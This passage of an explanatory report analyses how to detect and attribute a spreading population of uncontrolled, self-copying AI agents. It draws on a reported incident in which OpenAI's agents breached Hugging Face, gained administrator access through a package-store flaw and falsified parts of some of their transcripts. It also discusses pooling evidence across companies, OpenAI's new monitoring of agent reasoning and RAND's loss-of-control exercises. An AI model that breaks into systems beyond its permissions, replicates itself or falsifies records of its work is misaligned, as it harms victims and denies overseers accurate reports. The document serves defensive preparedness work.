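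OpenAI has since set a much shorter target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Its monitors now read agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even a population that doubles every hour would only double during an hour's delay, but OpenAI can read the reasoning only of agents that it runs itself.

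### Joining evidence from different companies

The July incident was easier to investigate than a rogue population would be, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's account as the victim's view, to which OpenAI added the missing part on 21 July. OpenAI had transcripts covering most of what its agents did, although Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. If the agents had been running a downloaded model on rented or hijacked chips, no company could have supplied the missing part, and investigators would have had to reconstruct it from many victims' records.

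Pooling those records could reveal a wider problem days or weeks sooner. Suppose the instances are spread evenly over 100 companies, and a company suspects a wider problem only after it has found two instances of its own. On average, it takes about 13 detections before two fall at the same company. If the companies pooled their records, the second detection anywhere would be enough. Detections accumulate in proportion to the population, so going from two to 13 takes 2.7 doublings, or eight days at three days per doubling. With 10,000 companies, the average is about 126 detections, and pooling saves 18 days.

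Pooling detections saves the most time for household devices. If a million households each had one or two devices that could run part of an agent, about 1,250 detections would pass before any household had a second one, and pooling would save four weeks. Households don't compare security logs, but an internet provider could pool detections for them, much as Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica Colombia were able to act against Mirai across their own networks.

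Two detections do not prove that a population is growing, since they could come from two criminals using the same tool. The clearest sign of growth is a count that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which takes about three doublings to see after the first detection. At three days per doubling, that is nine days, close to the ten-day lag assumed above. At 30 days per doubling, it is three months, in which the population would grow about eightfold, so the 1.26-fold growth given earlier for a slow population is probably too optimistic. The mistake is harmless because the population would still be only about a dozen instances.

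Investigators could shorten the wait by examining the first instance thoroughly instead of wiping it, since an agent that has copied itself may have left a record of where the copies went. AI models can speed up this work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would normally have taken days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. If a company discovered this problem during an outbreak, the delay could give the agent population time to double at least once.

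Several kinds of organisation could recognise that separate detections are related. The five largest owners of AI chips together hold 71 per cent of the world's stock, so evidence about data centre chips is much less scattered than in the example with 100 equal companies. Mandiant spent over 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in more than 16 industries in 2025 and could notice the same agent at two clients, but it sees a case only after someone asks for help. Model developers can also compare accounts, but only those that use their own models.

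### What RAND found about criteria and attribution

Even with pooled evidence, someone has to decide what counts as a warning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, found no agreement on the best warning signs that people were losing control of an AI system. Companies' safety frameworks also set no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The decision at OpenAI on 27 June, eleven months later, looks like an example of this gap, because the staff had the facts but no rule requiring them to stop.

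Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. OpenAI is now writing its own criteria, and unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a severity scale on which level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. Severity alone is a poor trigger for a doubling population, so a useful criterion would also have to include the growth rate. Six instances that do little harm would rank low on most scales, but if they doubled every day there would be about 6,000 of them ten days later.

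RAND's study also recommends that governments improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources. This would help most with rented chips, where a provider could at least identify accounts that started running similar agents at about the same time. It would help much less with hijacked machines and hardly at all with household devices.

In a second RAND study, *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) examined what governments would do with the evidence. They ran an exercise four times with participants playing senior US security officials. In the first round, the country suffers a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

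The week was scripted rather than estimated, but it happens to equal the time between Hugging Face cutting off the intruder and OpenAI finding the link. The players' choices are more informative. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so a wrong guess in the first week could have led the government to choose the wrong response while the agents kept spreading. Many thought that by the second round an effective response might be nearly impossible.

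Smith and colleagues also report that the government would have limited means of observing the agents itself and would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks to tell it what they saw. RAND has since run similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

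### How companies share evidence now

In July 2026, Hugging Face published a blog post about a break-in three days after it had cut off the intruder and reported the case to the police. OpenAI read about the break-in and got in touch. Once both companies knew they had findings to compare, they matched them in less than a day. Most of the recognition lag came earlier, when neither company had a reason to ask the other.

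Companies have an established routine for reporting software flaws. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package store, about the flaw that its agents had used to gain administrator access. That was a day after the second investigation began and five days before the breach of Hugging Face. But these reports are meant to get a flaw fixed, so they go to the company that can fix it. They need not mention that a group of agents found the flaw, and they do not reach the other companies those agents might attack next.

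OpenAI's new response plan covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which should help companies that agents have already broken into. Recognising a population early would also require telling companies that have found only one odd instance, or none yet, and nobody would think of those companies as affected.
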